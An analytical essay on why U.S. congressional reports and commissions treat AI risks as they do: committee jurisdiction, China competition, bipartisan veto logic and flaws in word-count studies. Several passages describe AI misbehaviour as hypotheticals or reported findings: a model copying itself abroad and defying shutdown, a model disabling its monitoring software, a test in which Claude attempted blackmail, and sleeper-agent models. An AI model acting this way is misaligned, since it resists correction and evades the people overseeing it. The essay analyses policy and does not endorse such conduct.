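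*Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, distinguishes the parties differently. It describes Republican bills in Congress as more concerned with how companies develop and deploy models, and Democratic bills as more concerned with what individuals do with them. If that is right, Republicans would be more likely than Democrats to write rules for frontier models. This is a journalist's interpretation and isn't based on a count, but it is compatible with Ha's finding that Republicans wrote more about security and risk.

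The other researcher, Chinnu Parinandi of the University of Colorado, and colleagues had people read 181 state bills from 2018 to 2022. They classed a bill as consumer protection if it mentioned safeguarding the public or equal opportunity. Democrats were more likely to back those bills, while support for the others, mostly about economic development, showed no clear party trend. Grossmann asked why lawmakers weren't treating AI as a possible cause of human extinction or mass unemployment. Parinandi replied that they saw it as "a fairly normal policy problem" because large companies, which regarded AI as a source of profit, were leading the discussion. The data end around when ChatGPT came out.

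### How counting rules change the answer

Word counts can mislead in more ways than the House report's single use of "catastrophic" suggests. Suppose a researcher searches three invented texts for that word.

| Text | Uses of "catastrophic" | Effect if it became law |
|---|---|---|
| "Before release, a developer shall test whether a model can help a user make a virus more contagious, and shall withhold it if it can." | 0 | A binding test for help with bioweapons |
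| "Members heard differing views on catastrophic risk and look forward to further discussion." | 1 | None |
| "No state may require a developer to assess or report catastrophic risk." | 1 | An end to state rules on the subject |

The search misses the only text that would protect anyone, and it scores a ban on safety rules the same as a polite remark.

Even a count of mentions of "artificial intelligence" depends on the counting rules. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) searched the Congressional Record for the full phrase, but not the abbreviation "AI," and counted multiple mentions in the same speech or event once. A speech that mentioned the phrase in passing therefore counted as much as one that repeated it throughout, and the count missed speeches that used only "AI."

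Copied bills can also inflate a count. When legislators in ten states introduce the same model bill, a simple tally counts ten expressions of concern, even though one organization may have written the text. The ACLU (2026) and a Brown University center compared 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions with one another.

Human coders avoid some of these errors, but their labels can be very broad. AGORA's "safety" tag covers both a provision on reviewing defenses against AI-enabled biological attacks and work to help military vehicles operate themselves where GPS is unavailable, so a chart of "safety" provisions would count them together.

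Language models can read far more documents than people can, but their mistakes are harder to spot. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which shows results from the same project as the federal scores, describes its findings as indicative. The project's staff correct misclassifications they find in spot checks, and a systematic validation study is still under way. An older version of the map warned that the model misinterpreted "governance failure" and that readers should disregard that category's high ranking. Hung and colleagues' scoring rules are meant to prevent this error, but governance failure still ranks second in their results, with 267 documents.

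The fourth-ranked risk, "competitive dynamics", also looks doubtful. This is the risk that a race between companies or countries leads developers to release unsafe systems. The model found it in 251 documents, more than a third of the sample, though only 41 of them reached good coverage. It would be surprising if so many federal texts warned against racing, since many call for the United States to win. The model may have counted support for the race as concern about it.

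The weapons figures are uncertain too, because the definitions of weapons and fraud are swapped in Hung and colleagues' printed appendix. If that is only a printing error, the counts are unaffected. If the model used the swapped definitions, some of the 112 weapons documents are about scams, and the true count for weapons could be nearer 160. The figure for AI with conflicting goals isn't affected in either case.

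Using a different model could also change the scores. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that commercial language models rate the same policy differently depending on the model and the wording of the request, and that users can seldom see the value judgments behind the ratings.

The choice of documents may matter more than any of this. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored 21 AI laws and policies on 29 risks, using a scale from 0 to 3. The average was 0.64. The highest-scoring group was "alignment and control," at 1.04, ahead of security and well ahead of economic risks. Hung and colleagues, however, found the category nearest to control close to the bottom. Both results can be right, since a short list of prominent policies will include the few that deal with frontier models, while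 hundreds of defense provisions and minor bills will outnumber them in a larger set.

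## How does committee structure decide which risks get a chapter?

The House task force gave agriculture its own chapter but did not give one to the dangers of frontier models. This choice is easier to explain if members divided the work by committee than if they ranked risks by size, because the House has had an agriculture committee since 1820 and has never had one for AI.

Under the proposed mechanism, party leaders choose members to speak for the committees with an interest in AI. Those members and their staff write about the subjects their committees handle, because they know the agencies and laws involved and could later turn a recommendation into a bill. Each subject then becomes a chapter. A risk that belongs to no committee can be left out even if nobody objects to including it, because no member has the job of writing about it.

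Loss of control may be neglected because it falls partly to several committees, each of which can reasonably leave it to the others. The Financial Services Committee oversees the bank regulators, so it would expect to deal with a bank whose lending software turns people down because of their ZIP codes. But if a model copied itself to rented servers in three countries and its developer could not shut the copies down, five committees would each have a part. Science, Space, and Technology oversees the federal body that tests models, Judiciary handles computer crime, Energy and Commerce handles communications networks, Homeland Security handles the defense of federal systems, and Foreign Affairs would hear from the other governments.

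### Fifteen chapters and their owners

The task force's 24 members came from 20 committees. The table matches each chapter to the House committee whose jurisdiction best fits its subject, though some matches are judgment calls.

| Chapter | Main committee |
|---|---|
| Government use of AI | Oversight and Accountability |
| Preemption of state law | None |
| Data privacy | Energy and Commerce |
| National security | Armed Services |
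| Research and standards | Science, Space, and Technology |
| Civil rights | Judiciary |
| Education and the workforce | Education and the Workforce |
| Intellectual property | Judiciary |
| Content authenticity | None |
| Open and closed systems | None |
| Energy | Energy and Commerce |
| Small business | Small Business |
| Agriculture | Agriculture |
| Health care | Energy and Commerce |
| Financial services | Financial Services |

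Twelve chapters each fall clearly under one main committee, with nine committees covering them all. Some members fit the pattern too. Darrell Issa of California chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on intellectual property, and French Hill of Arkansas helped lead the Financial Services Committee's working group on AI.

The spread of members across committees is weaker evidence than it looks. Most House members sit on two committees, so almost any twenty-four members interested in AI would have covered much of the list.

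The task force's principle of relying on regulators in each sector would have produced a similar table of contents, because committee jurisdictions largely follow the same sectors. Bank regulators answer to Financial Services, the Department of Agriculture to the Agriculture Committee, and the Food and Drug Administration largely to Energy and Commerce.

The three chapters without a main committee weaken the case that committee structure decides which risks get a chapter. Preemption could affect any state law on AI. Content authenticity concerns artists, broadcasters and election officials, who deal with different committees. The chapter on open and closed systems is about how a developer releases a model, regardless of how people use it. If members could write that chapter without a main committee, they could have written one on frontier models. Frontier models were also the subject of a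 live dispute. California's legislature passed a bill in August 2024 that would have required safety precautions for the most powerful models, and the governor vetoed it in September, less than three months before the House report came out.

Some committees got no chapter, including Transportation and Infrastructure, whose work covers self-driving trucks, and Veterans' Affairs, which oversees a department that runs a huge health system. Having a committee helped a subject get a chapter, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient.

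Jurisdiction better explains why some catastrophic risks get more attention than others. The House Energy and Commerce Committee handles public health, so AI-assisted biological weapons fall within its existing work. The committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) describes a December 2025 hearing by its investigations subcommittee on biosecurity "at the intersection of AI and biology." The subcommittee's chairman, John Joyce of Pennsylvania, a physician, said the government must keep assessing whether its safeguards and reporting systems are adequate. Members could treat the danger as a new version of a familiar problem, whereas loss of control has no older counterpart.

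Committees also choose how to treat the subjects in their jurisdiction. The House Science Committee has the best claim to the testing of advanced models, but its *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026), held on December 1, was about how AI "is improving American lives and advancing discovery." Chairs set the agenda, so they can hold a hearing on benefits even after a year of serious AI incidents.

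### What the senators handed over

The Roadmap says its four senators wanted to complement the usual committee process because AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee," but it returns most of their questions to the committees.

The section on risk addressed most of its requests to "the relevant committees" without naming them, while the request for emergency money named the Appropriations Committee. A chair who receives a request addressed to all relevant committees can assume that someone else is dealing with it.

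A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) warned that this deference to committees could delay legislation "until it is too late for effective policy intervention." The institute accepted that such deference was normal but objected that committees would have to consider the questions and develop frameworks before drafting laws, and that the November election might change their priorities and members in the meantime.

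The institute also argued that general-purpose systems fit poorly into the committee system. If schools, hospitals, banks, factories and the military all use the same model, it is hard to tell which laws and authorities govern it. The institute wanted Congress to set up a central federal authority for the most advanced systems, perhaps starting inside the Department of Commerce or the Department of Energy. This authority would also advise other agencies on AI in their own fields. It would make one part of the executive branch responsible for frontier risk, but Congress would still have to decide which committee oversaw it.

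*Senate Releases Bipartisan AI Roadmap* (Stimers, Wooten and Serafino, 2024) reported that the senators expected no comprehensive law that year but wanted several "base hits," meaning small bills on separate issues. The Rules Committee approved three bills on AI and elections the day the Roadmap came out. In July 2024 the Commerce Committee approved a batch that included the CREATE AI Act, on research computing, and the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the U.S. AI Safety Institute a basis in law. The Roadmap had mentioned both of these bills, but Congress enacted neither before the session ended in January 2025.

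The Take It Down Act was a later, modest success. President Trump signed it in May 2025, and it requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. The Senate Commerce Committee had approved a version the previous July. The bill dealt with an everyday harm that both parties condemned, and one committee in each chamber could clearly handle it.

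Legislation on frontier models moved more slowly. In June 2026, the House Science Committee advanced Rep. Obernolte's bill to write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A Senate committee had approved the same step almost two years earlier, when the center was called the AI Safety Institute. The Senate's request for a framework on mandatory testing before release had not led to a federal law either. In September 2026, Rep. Trahan's office said the FRONTIER Act would set the first federal safety rules for the most powerful systems.

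The institute was therefore right about the delay. But committee structure does not explain why the Roadmap left out loss of control, because the senators chose their own headings and wrote the text before any committee received it.

### One bill, two committees

A report chapter needs a willing author, but the House sends every bill to at least one committee as soon as a member introduces it, even if no committee clearly covers its subject.

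On July 23, 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees. Energy and Commerce was the main one, and the Science Committee was an addition, with the Speaker to decide later how long it could keep the bill. Each committee was to consider only the provisions within its jurisdiction. The bill's official purpose is oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce," a phrase that suggests Energy and Commerce's jurisdiction, while the Science Committee handles testing and standards.

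People often call this a joint referral, though the House abolished formal joint referrals in 1995. Under the old rule, several committees could receive a bill with none of them in charge. The Speaker must now name a primary committee, here Energy and Commerce, and may add others. Once the primary committee reports the bill, the Speaker can give the second committee a deadline. The second committee may hold its own hearings and propose amendments, let the deadline pass, or waive its turn, usually through an exchange of letters that reserves its claim to the subject. If both committees amend the bill, somebody has to reconcile the two versions before a vote.

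Each added committee gives another chair a chance to stall the bill and more members a chance to cut something from it. Two of the bill's supporters are well placed, with Obernolte on both committees and Trahan on Energy and Commerce, but it was still pending in Energy and Commerce four months after its introduction.

By then, however, many AI bills had already cleared their committees. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) describes a September 16 letter in which ten House members asked their leaders for urgent action on AI and said that committees had already reported "dozens of bipartisan bills." The leaders had not brought those bills to a vote, so the obstacle for these bills was the House floor, where the Speaker and the majority leader control the schedule.

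Six of the ten signers, including Obernolte and Lieu, had served on the task force. In 2024 they signed a report that barely mentioned catastrophic risk, but in 2026 they asked for laws "before true catastrophes occur." The House's committees were essentially the same in both years, so something else must explain the shift.

### Proposals for a new committee

If the problem is that no committee is responsible for the most serious risks, Congress could create one that is, as several people proposed in the autumn of 2026. In Congress, unlike in Britain, a select committee is usually a temporary panel for one subject. A joint committee has members from both chambers.

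The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, makes the narrowest proposal. Its article *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* calls for a panel on the danger of automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors and could improve faster than people can check them. When the task force reported in 2024, the think tank praised it in *CAP Commends Bipartisan Report on Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence* for seeking common ground on privacy, worker protections and bias, but the report had no chapter on automated AI research.

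Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who co-chaired the task force with Obernolte, has proposed a House select committee, but he does not seem to want legislation to wait for one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to create powers to shut down frontier AI before the session ended.

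Two senators made similar proposals. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico urged the leaders of both parties to create a bipartisan select committee, arguing that Congress needs a dedicated institution to keep pace with AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer to lead the Senate's Democrats, wants a bipartisan joint committee because AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). He would also give the existing committees a larger role in oversight and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice until 1995.

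John Hickenlooper of Colorado suggested a select committee in a November letter to Schumer and Van Hollen (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also asked the next majority leader to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, so that AI systems cannot advance "beyond our ability to control them." But he wrote that the committee would help by "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust." Republicans would have little reason to join a panel with that purpose, and whatever it published would not be a consensus document.

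The most practical objection to giving a select committee power over AI bills is that it would take that power from the chairs of the standing committees, who have waited years for their positions and whose votes the leaders need. The usual compromise is to let the new panel hold hearings and write reports but not handle bills, so its recommendations go back to the same standing committees. Hickenlooper anticipates this objection in his letter by saying the panel would "complement" the standing committees.

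A new panel also takes time to set up. The chamber has to pass a resolution, leaders have to choose members, and the members have to hire staff. Giella reported that Schumer's alternative is to work with the incoming committee chairs on an agenda that could start in January 2027. That would be quicker, but it would leave the old division of subjects in place.

Earlier panels have a mixed record. In 2007 House Democrats created a select committee on energy independence and global warming, but it could not handle bills. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, said such committees were about as useful as feathers on a fish. The climate bill that passed the House in 2009 went through Energy and Commerce, and the Senate never voted on it. Republicans closed the select committee after winning the House.

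The 2011 Joint Select Committee on Deficit Reduction had much more power. If a majority of its twelve members, six from each party, had agreed on a bill, both chambers would have had to vote on it without amendments or a filibuster. The members could not agree and proposed nothing. Other committees could not have used their jurisdiction to block a bill, but each party's members still needed at least one vote from the other party.

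A House select committee worked quickly in 2002. Its nine members, mostly party leaders, combined recommendations from the standing committees into the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security. The House passed the bill about five weeks after setting up the committee, and it became law that November. The committee could send its bill to the floor, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, both parties wanted a new department, although they disagreed over the employment rights of its staff.

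Members would also have to agree on what an AI committee was for. The House already has a Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, whose remit of strategic competition has let it examine AI without being the committee responsible for it. The transcript of its June 2025 hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead," records eight Republicans and eight Democrats present.

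## Does competition with China push safety concerns out, or change their form?

John Moolenaar of Michigan, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called a June 2025 hearing to examine how the United States could "outpace authoritarian regimes" in AI (House Select Committee on China, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge*, 2025). The committee's senior Democrat used it to warn about AI escaping human control, so framing a hearing around competition evidently doesn't always exclude that concern.

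The effect of competition with China depends on how drafters handle a risk. Suppose staff learn that a new AI model can switch off the software that monitors it. They might leave this out of their report because testing for it would delay American models (exclusion). They might instead write that Chinese companies could release such models untested, which keeps the danger in the text but attributes it to an adversary (translation). Or they might recommend tests, arguing that the armed forces won't buy models they can't trust, which justifies a safety measure as a way for the United States to lead (support).

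All three drafts could come from people who badly want the United States to win. But the exclusion draft leads to no action, the translation draft leads to action against China, and only the support draft leads to tests of American models.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Members of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) unanimously approved the final report they delivered in March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The report is more than 750 pages long and contains clear examples of both translation and support.

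*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the fourth chapter of NSCAI's report, shifts the safety concern from American weapons to those of competitors. The commissioners judged that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human authorizes their use, and that existing Defense Department procedures can ensure that American weapons of this kind are safe and reliable. They also judged that "there is little evidence that U.S. competitors have equivalent rigorous procedures."

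The commissioners had some grounds for doubting Russian and Chinese review procedures. Russia had used unmanned ground vehicles in Syria that performed poorly, and a Chinese manufacturer was advertising an armed drone, the Blowfish A3, as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. Neither government had published anything like the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. But the commissioners wrote that the two countries' review processes were "secret, if they exist at all," so they were inferring that the procedures were bad partly because none had been published.

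The chapter's explanation of the danger applies to every country, including the United States. The commissioners expected battlefield success to depend increasingly on AI, which could pressure states to "rapidly field new and untested systems" and to choose designs that react too fast for people to oversee. But the commissioners treated this pressure mainly as a reason to worry about Russia and China.

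NSCAI's seventh chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, expressed much less confidence in American testing than the weapons chapter did. It said that traditional testing methods could not give enough assurance about AI, that agencies lacked common measures of trustworthiness, and that the government would need "an entirely new type" of testing. The weapons chapter refers readers to these recommendations, but someone who read only its four judgments would conclude that weak testing was chiefly a foreign problem.

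Translation did not stop the commission from making serious recommendations. It made five on the strategic risks of AI in weapons.

| Danger | What the commissioners recommended |
|---|---|
| A state lets AI authorize the use of nuclear weapons | State publicly that only humans may authorize it, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China |
| AI systems escalate a conflict that nobody intended | Discuss the risk in the existing security dialogue with Russia, and create a similar one with China |
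| Poorly designed weapons behave unpredictably | Develop standards for design, testing and use with allies |
| States cannot verify one another's compliance with arms control agreements | Develop technical means of verification that do not reveal sensitive details |
| Autonomous weapons spread without control | Fund research on features that prevent unauthorized use or reprogramming |

Some of these ideas are surprisingly cooperative for a report about outcompeting rivals. The commissioners suggested an agreement on encounters between autonomous military systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and "automated escalation tripwires" to prevent such systems from escalating a conflict without human intervention. They were also willing to consider sharing safeguards with Moscow and Beijing, citing as precedent the American decision in the 1970s to give the Soviet Union technology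 that prevents the unauthorized arming of nuclear weapons.

However, they rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons. They wrote that states had not agreed on a definition and that inspectors would need access to the weapons' code to check compliance. They also expected that Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones," so a treaty would mainly restrain countries that obey the law. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts this position with that of human rights and arms control groups, which doubt that fully autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war.

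This comes closer to pushing a safety concern out, though the commissioners rejected a remedy while still acknowledging the risk. The difficulty of verification can't be the whole reason they rejected the ban, because they recommended a pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches while accepting that nobody could verify it. They thought the pledge might make each side less afraid of the other. Unlike the pledge, which would have restated existing American policy, the ban would have taken weapons away from American forces.

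The weapons chapter includes a recommendation on preventing "the proliferation or loss of control" of certain autonomous weapons. The surrounding text is about terrorists and other unauthorized users getting hold of them, so a word search for "loss of control" would find a passage about keeping custody of weapons.

Elsewhere in the final report, the commissioners acknowledged that more general AI could be dangerous and called for research on aligning AI systems with human values. Neither chamber's main bipartisan report went that far in 2024. The commissioners' discussion of these risks is a small part of a very long report, but competition with China may not be the reason. In a January 2021 draft, NSCAI had described breakthroughs toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "decades away and in no way guaranteed," while urging the country not to shy away from working toward them. Commissioners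 who thought AGI was that distant had little reason to spend many pages on controlling it.

### Testing as a way to lead

The commission's case for better testing is the clearest example of competition supporting safety work. In chapter 7 of its report, the commission argued that if AI systems often fail or behave unpredictably, leaders won't adopt them, operators won't use them and "Congress will not fund them." By this reasoning, safety work helps the country put AI into service faster than its rivals.

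Based on this argument, the commissioners asked for more research on making AI secure, robust and easier to interpret, new test ranges at the Defense Department, and regularly updated standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They wanted a full-time official for responsible AI in every department critical to national security and in each branch of the armed services. They also asked for audits, protection for people who raise concerns, and the ability to fix critical flaws "in time to prevent inadvertent disasters."

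The argument works best for failures that the buyer would notice. An army that relies on software to recognize targets will want to know if it mistakes buses for tanks, because such mistakes make it less useful. The argument applies less easily to a model that performs superbly but might resist correction. Such a model could win every contract it competed for, and its users might see no reason to distrust it until something went badly wrong. A drafter who justifies tests only by their value for adoption has no good argument for testing a product that an agency is already happy with.

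The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race," also called for research on AI control, so federal policy still paired leadership with safety after the commission ended.

### A Manhattan Project without safety conditions

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on relations with China. Party leaders in the House and Senate appoint its twelve members, all of whom voted for its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The first of the report's 32 recommendations is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defines AGI as AI that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task."

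The commissioners listed two specific actions. Congress would authorize the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and would fund those contracts. The secretary of defense would give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that lets certain government orders go ahead of others. The commissioners attached no conditions about testing the resulting system, keeping it under control or deciding whether to switch it on.

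The commissioners did recommend investigating whether Congress could rely on safety certificates for consumer products and medical devices imported from China. They therefore sought more scrutiny of those imports than of an AI system that, by their own definition, would outthink everyone.

The commission's mandate could be an innocent explanation for this. Congress created it to study the national security implications of trade and economic relations with China, which covers unsafe imports but doesn't obviously cover the behavior of American AI. The explanation is incomplete, though, because a federal program to build AGI is also far from trade policy. The report's key findings on AI follow the same pattern, comparing the two countries' chips, computing power, models and data to assess which is ahead.

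The recommendation uses a race framing and includes no safety conditions, but the reason for leaving them out is less clear. The commissioners heard 59 witnesses at six hearings that year, including one hearing on emerging technologies. The report does not record anyone proposing a safety condition and being refused because it would slow the program. The omission is therefore consistent with the view that competition pushed safety concerns out, but does not prove it.

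People outside the commission have openly argued for excluding safety concerns. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts about AI's future, including *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by Marc Andreessen, an investor who later attended the Senate's forum on innovation. According to the paper, the accelerationist movement that the manifesto represents treats regulation as "a threat to innovation and geopolitical advantage." The paper also finds that the manifesto portrays people who urge caution as obstacles to progress. But it examines only one prominent text from each camp, and a close reading can't show whether the argument persuaded any commissioner.

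The commission's proposed race program could have included safety measures, but the commissioners asked only for money, contracts and priority. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites the recommendation and argues that private companies may be unable to make very powerful AI safe and secure. It also cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined foreign governments from stealing model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work. Federal control could therefore support safety if the law establishing the program required safety measures.

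The commissioners' recommendation suited the politics of the time. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of them that February, described "a broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China" and reported that Congress and the Trump administration had little interest in regulating the AI industry.

### The Select Committee hears about rogue AI

The three witnesses at the June 2025 hearing were Thomas Mahnken, who ran a defense think tank; Jack Clark of Anthropic; and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

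Mahnken (2025), in *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, described a long contest with China that would shape the global political order for decades. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, accepted the contest but called winning "necessary but not sufficient" and told members that the country also had to get safety right. This is a weaker form of support than NSCAI's, since Clark presented safety as a goal alongside winning and didn't rest the whole case for safety on leadership. Clark also spoke for a company that sells AI and stands to gain from policies that favor American developers.

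Members went further than the hearing's title suggested. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a newsletter post, quotes AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford's account of the hearing. In his account, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control." Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test scenario in which Anthropic's model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer. He also raised research on "sleeper agents," AI models that could behave normally for months before doing something harmful. Wildeford thought no congressional discussion had ever taken AGI so seriously.

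An army and a sleeper agent are things a foreign enemy sends. These terms let members of a committee on strategic competition discuss loss of control in familiar language, with the AI itself as the adversary. The term "sleeper agents" came from Anthropic's researchers, not Dunn, so experts helped with this reframing too. It changes the source of the danger less than NSCAI's reframing did, because the army in Krishnamoorthi's warning belongs to no foreign government.

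Some of the committee's later questions also allowed for restraint. In *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked for the most important "non-negotiable norms" on military uses of AI. Such norms would bind American forces as well as Chinese ones.

The hearing is good evidence that members of both parties could raise loss of control while discussing China, but it doesn't establish that they would have kept the subject in a joint report. Krishnamoorthi could show a film clip without anyone's permission, and Republicans who disliked the comparison could ignore it.

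### Why weapons and hacking fit more easily

The US government can respond to a foreign AI-enabled attack without delaying an American company's next model. If a foreign intelligence service used an AI model to break into the controls of an American water utility, intelligence agencies could look for the hackers, prosecutors could indict them, the Treasury could impose sanctions on their employer, and the Commerce Department could restrict sales of advanced chips to their country.

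If a model built in California copied itself to servers in Oregon and kept running after its developer ordered it to stop, officials would have no foreign government to deter or sanction. The useful measures would have been earlier tests, monitoring and perhaps a delayed release, all carried out by an American company. A drafter who thinks mainly about the race with China will see the drawbacks of those measures more readily than the benefits.

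With CBRN weapons, as in the water utility case, AI only makes a known enemy more capable, because governments already track the states and terrorist groups that want such weapons. The House task force's national security chapter fits this pattern. As Kudrin and colleagues noted, the task force's members wrote that the Chinese Communist Party's lower standards for using AI as a weapon raised "grave concerns."

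Drafters can present loss of control as a threat from China, but doing so changes the remedy. If the concern is that careless Chinese developers will release an uncontrollable model, the obvious response is to restrict China's access to chips, which might help but does nothing about an uncontrollable American model. If the concern is that China will steal a dangerous model, companies have to guard its weights more closely. This is more useful against loss of control, because some of the same barriers would make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company's systems. Guarding the weights still doesn't ensure that the developer can correct a model running on those systems.

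Security specialists don't have to make these substitutions. In a January report on a forum at the Capitol, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) listed "loss-of-control risks in which systems pursue misaligned objectives" alongside the spread of weapons of mass destruction and destabilizing military and cyber activities. Participants broadly agreed on these dangers, though they were unsure when the dangers would arrive and disputed the concept of AGI. But they had less at stake than legislators because they weren't drafting rules that would slow anyone down.

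### What an experiment on legislators found

The cases above don't show whether the framing itself had an effect, because commissioners who already cared little about AI safety may have preferred to write about a race. An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning the framing at random.

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff ran an experiment on state legislators, published in 2023 in the *Policy Studies Journal*. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed 7,355 legislators across the country about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information, and a control group received more basic material. The researchers also varied the subject, with some emails covering AI's ethical and social effects and others covering economic and technological competition. They measured engagement mainly by whether recipients clicked on links to learn more.

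Emails with stories or expert information drew more engagement from legislators than the control emails, and stories did about as well as expert information. Framing AI around competition had no clear advantage over framing it around ethics. This counts against a common assumption among advocates that legislators will pay attention to AI only if someone mentions competition.

But the experiment measured whether legislators clicked to learn more, and they would exclude a concern later, when deciding what to write. The ethical emails also weren't about AI escaping human control, and state legislators aren't responsible for competing with foreign militaries. A closer test would give congressional staff the same briefing on several AI risks, add a page about China to a random half of the copies, and compare which risks appeared in the memos they wrote afterward.

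### Is race rhetoric itself a danger?

In their influential 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes rivals more suspicious and cooperation on safety harder. Such talk can also start a race, as each government responds to the other's speeches by speeding up. Developers in a real race have a reason to cut corners on safety, since the careful ones may lose. A decisive victory would also be dangerous, because one state or company might gain far too much power.

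NSCAI's commissioners, who believed in the competition with China, accepted part of this reasoning. They compared automated nuclear command to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what seems safest for itself and both end up worse off. They argued that a country has less incentive to automate its launch systems if it trusts its rivals not to automate theirs. The same logic would apply to skipping tests on a frontier model.

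The usual reply is that the rivalry exists whatever Americans call it. China is developing AI for autonomous vehicles, military decision-making and what the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission calls cognitive warfare. If the United States slowed down alone, a government with less public oversight might take the lead, and the world would be no safer. NSCAI's doubts about Russian and Chinese promises and Clark's claim that winning is necessary are versions of this argument.

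The reply is a fairly strong argument against unilateral restraint, such as a long American pause that China ignored, but a much weaker one for leaving safety out altogether. Testing whether a model will obey a shutdown order doesn't require China's agreement, and the American military would gain little by getting AI first if it couldn't control it.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht defends treating AI as a security matter because some of its risks are security risks, but warns that this approach could put frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees." Leicht proposes dividing authority between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside organizations. A secret federal race to AGI would make that division difficult, because outside testers can't check a system they aren't allowed to see.

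## What does the need for agreement between parties remove, and what does it let through?

If every member of a panel must approve its report, any one of them can refuse to sign until a passage is cut. By this argument, the published text goes only as far on each risk as the most reluctant member will allow.

Political scientists have made this argument in general terms. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, used the term "veto player" for any person or body who must agree before a policy can change. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their views, the fewer changes all of them will accept. In a review of this research, Ganghof (2003) described the simple idea behind it, that people who hold a veto use it to further their own interests.

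A cautious compromise can be a good result. Dragu and Simpson, in *Veto players, policy change, and institutional design*, modeled two veto players who want policy to move in the same direction but aren't sure how far the other wants to go. The two do best overall under rules that adopt the policy preferred by the player who wants less change. But the model assumes both want some change, so it doesn't cover a member who thinks a risk is imaginary.

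### Four members and five risks

Suppose four members of Congress are writing a report on AI. The table shows the strongest statement each would accept on each of five risks. The strongest a report can make is a recommendation. If all four must agree, the report can go only as far as the most reluctant member will accept on each risk. Under majority rule, it can go as far as any three will accept.

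| Risk | Free-market Republican | Defense-minded Republican | Pro-labor Democrat | Civil rights Democrat | Result under unanimity | Result under a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake intimate images | Recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation |
| AI-assisted bioweapons | Recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation |
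| Biased hiring software | Named | Named | Recommendation | Recommendation | Named | Named |
| Job losses | Named | Recommendation | Recommendation | Explained | Named | Explained |
| Loss of control | Absent | Recommendation | Recommendation | Explained | Absent | Explained |

Two panel members would recommend tests for loss of control, and a third would at least explain the danger. The free-market Republican considers it science fiction and won't accept even the phrase, so requiring unanimity would remove the topic. A majority vote would restore a paragraph on it, but wouldn't change how the panel treats biased hiring software, because the members are evenly split on that issue.

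Requiring unanimity usually weakens how a document treats disputed risks rather than removing them. Job losses and hiring bias, for example, remain as items on a list. A risk is left out only if someone objects to any mention of it.

These results assume that members settle each risk separately. If they bargain over the whole report, the free-market Republican might accept a paragraph explaining loss of control in return for leaving out job losses. The report would then explain a risk that one signer would otherwise have kept out, and omit job losses, which all four were willing to mention.

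### What bipartisan commissions have agreed on

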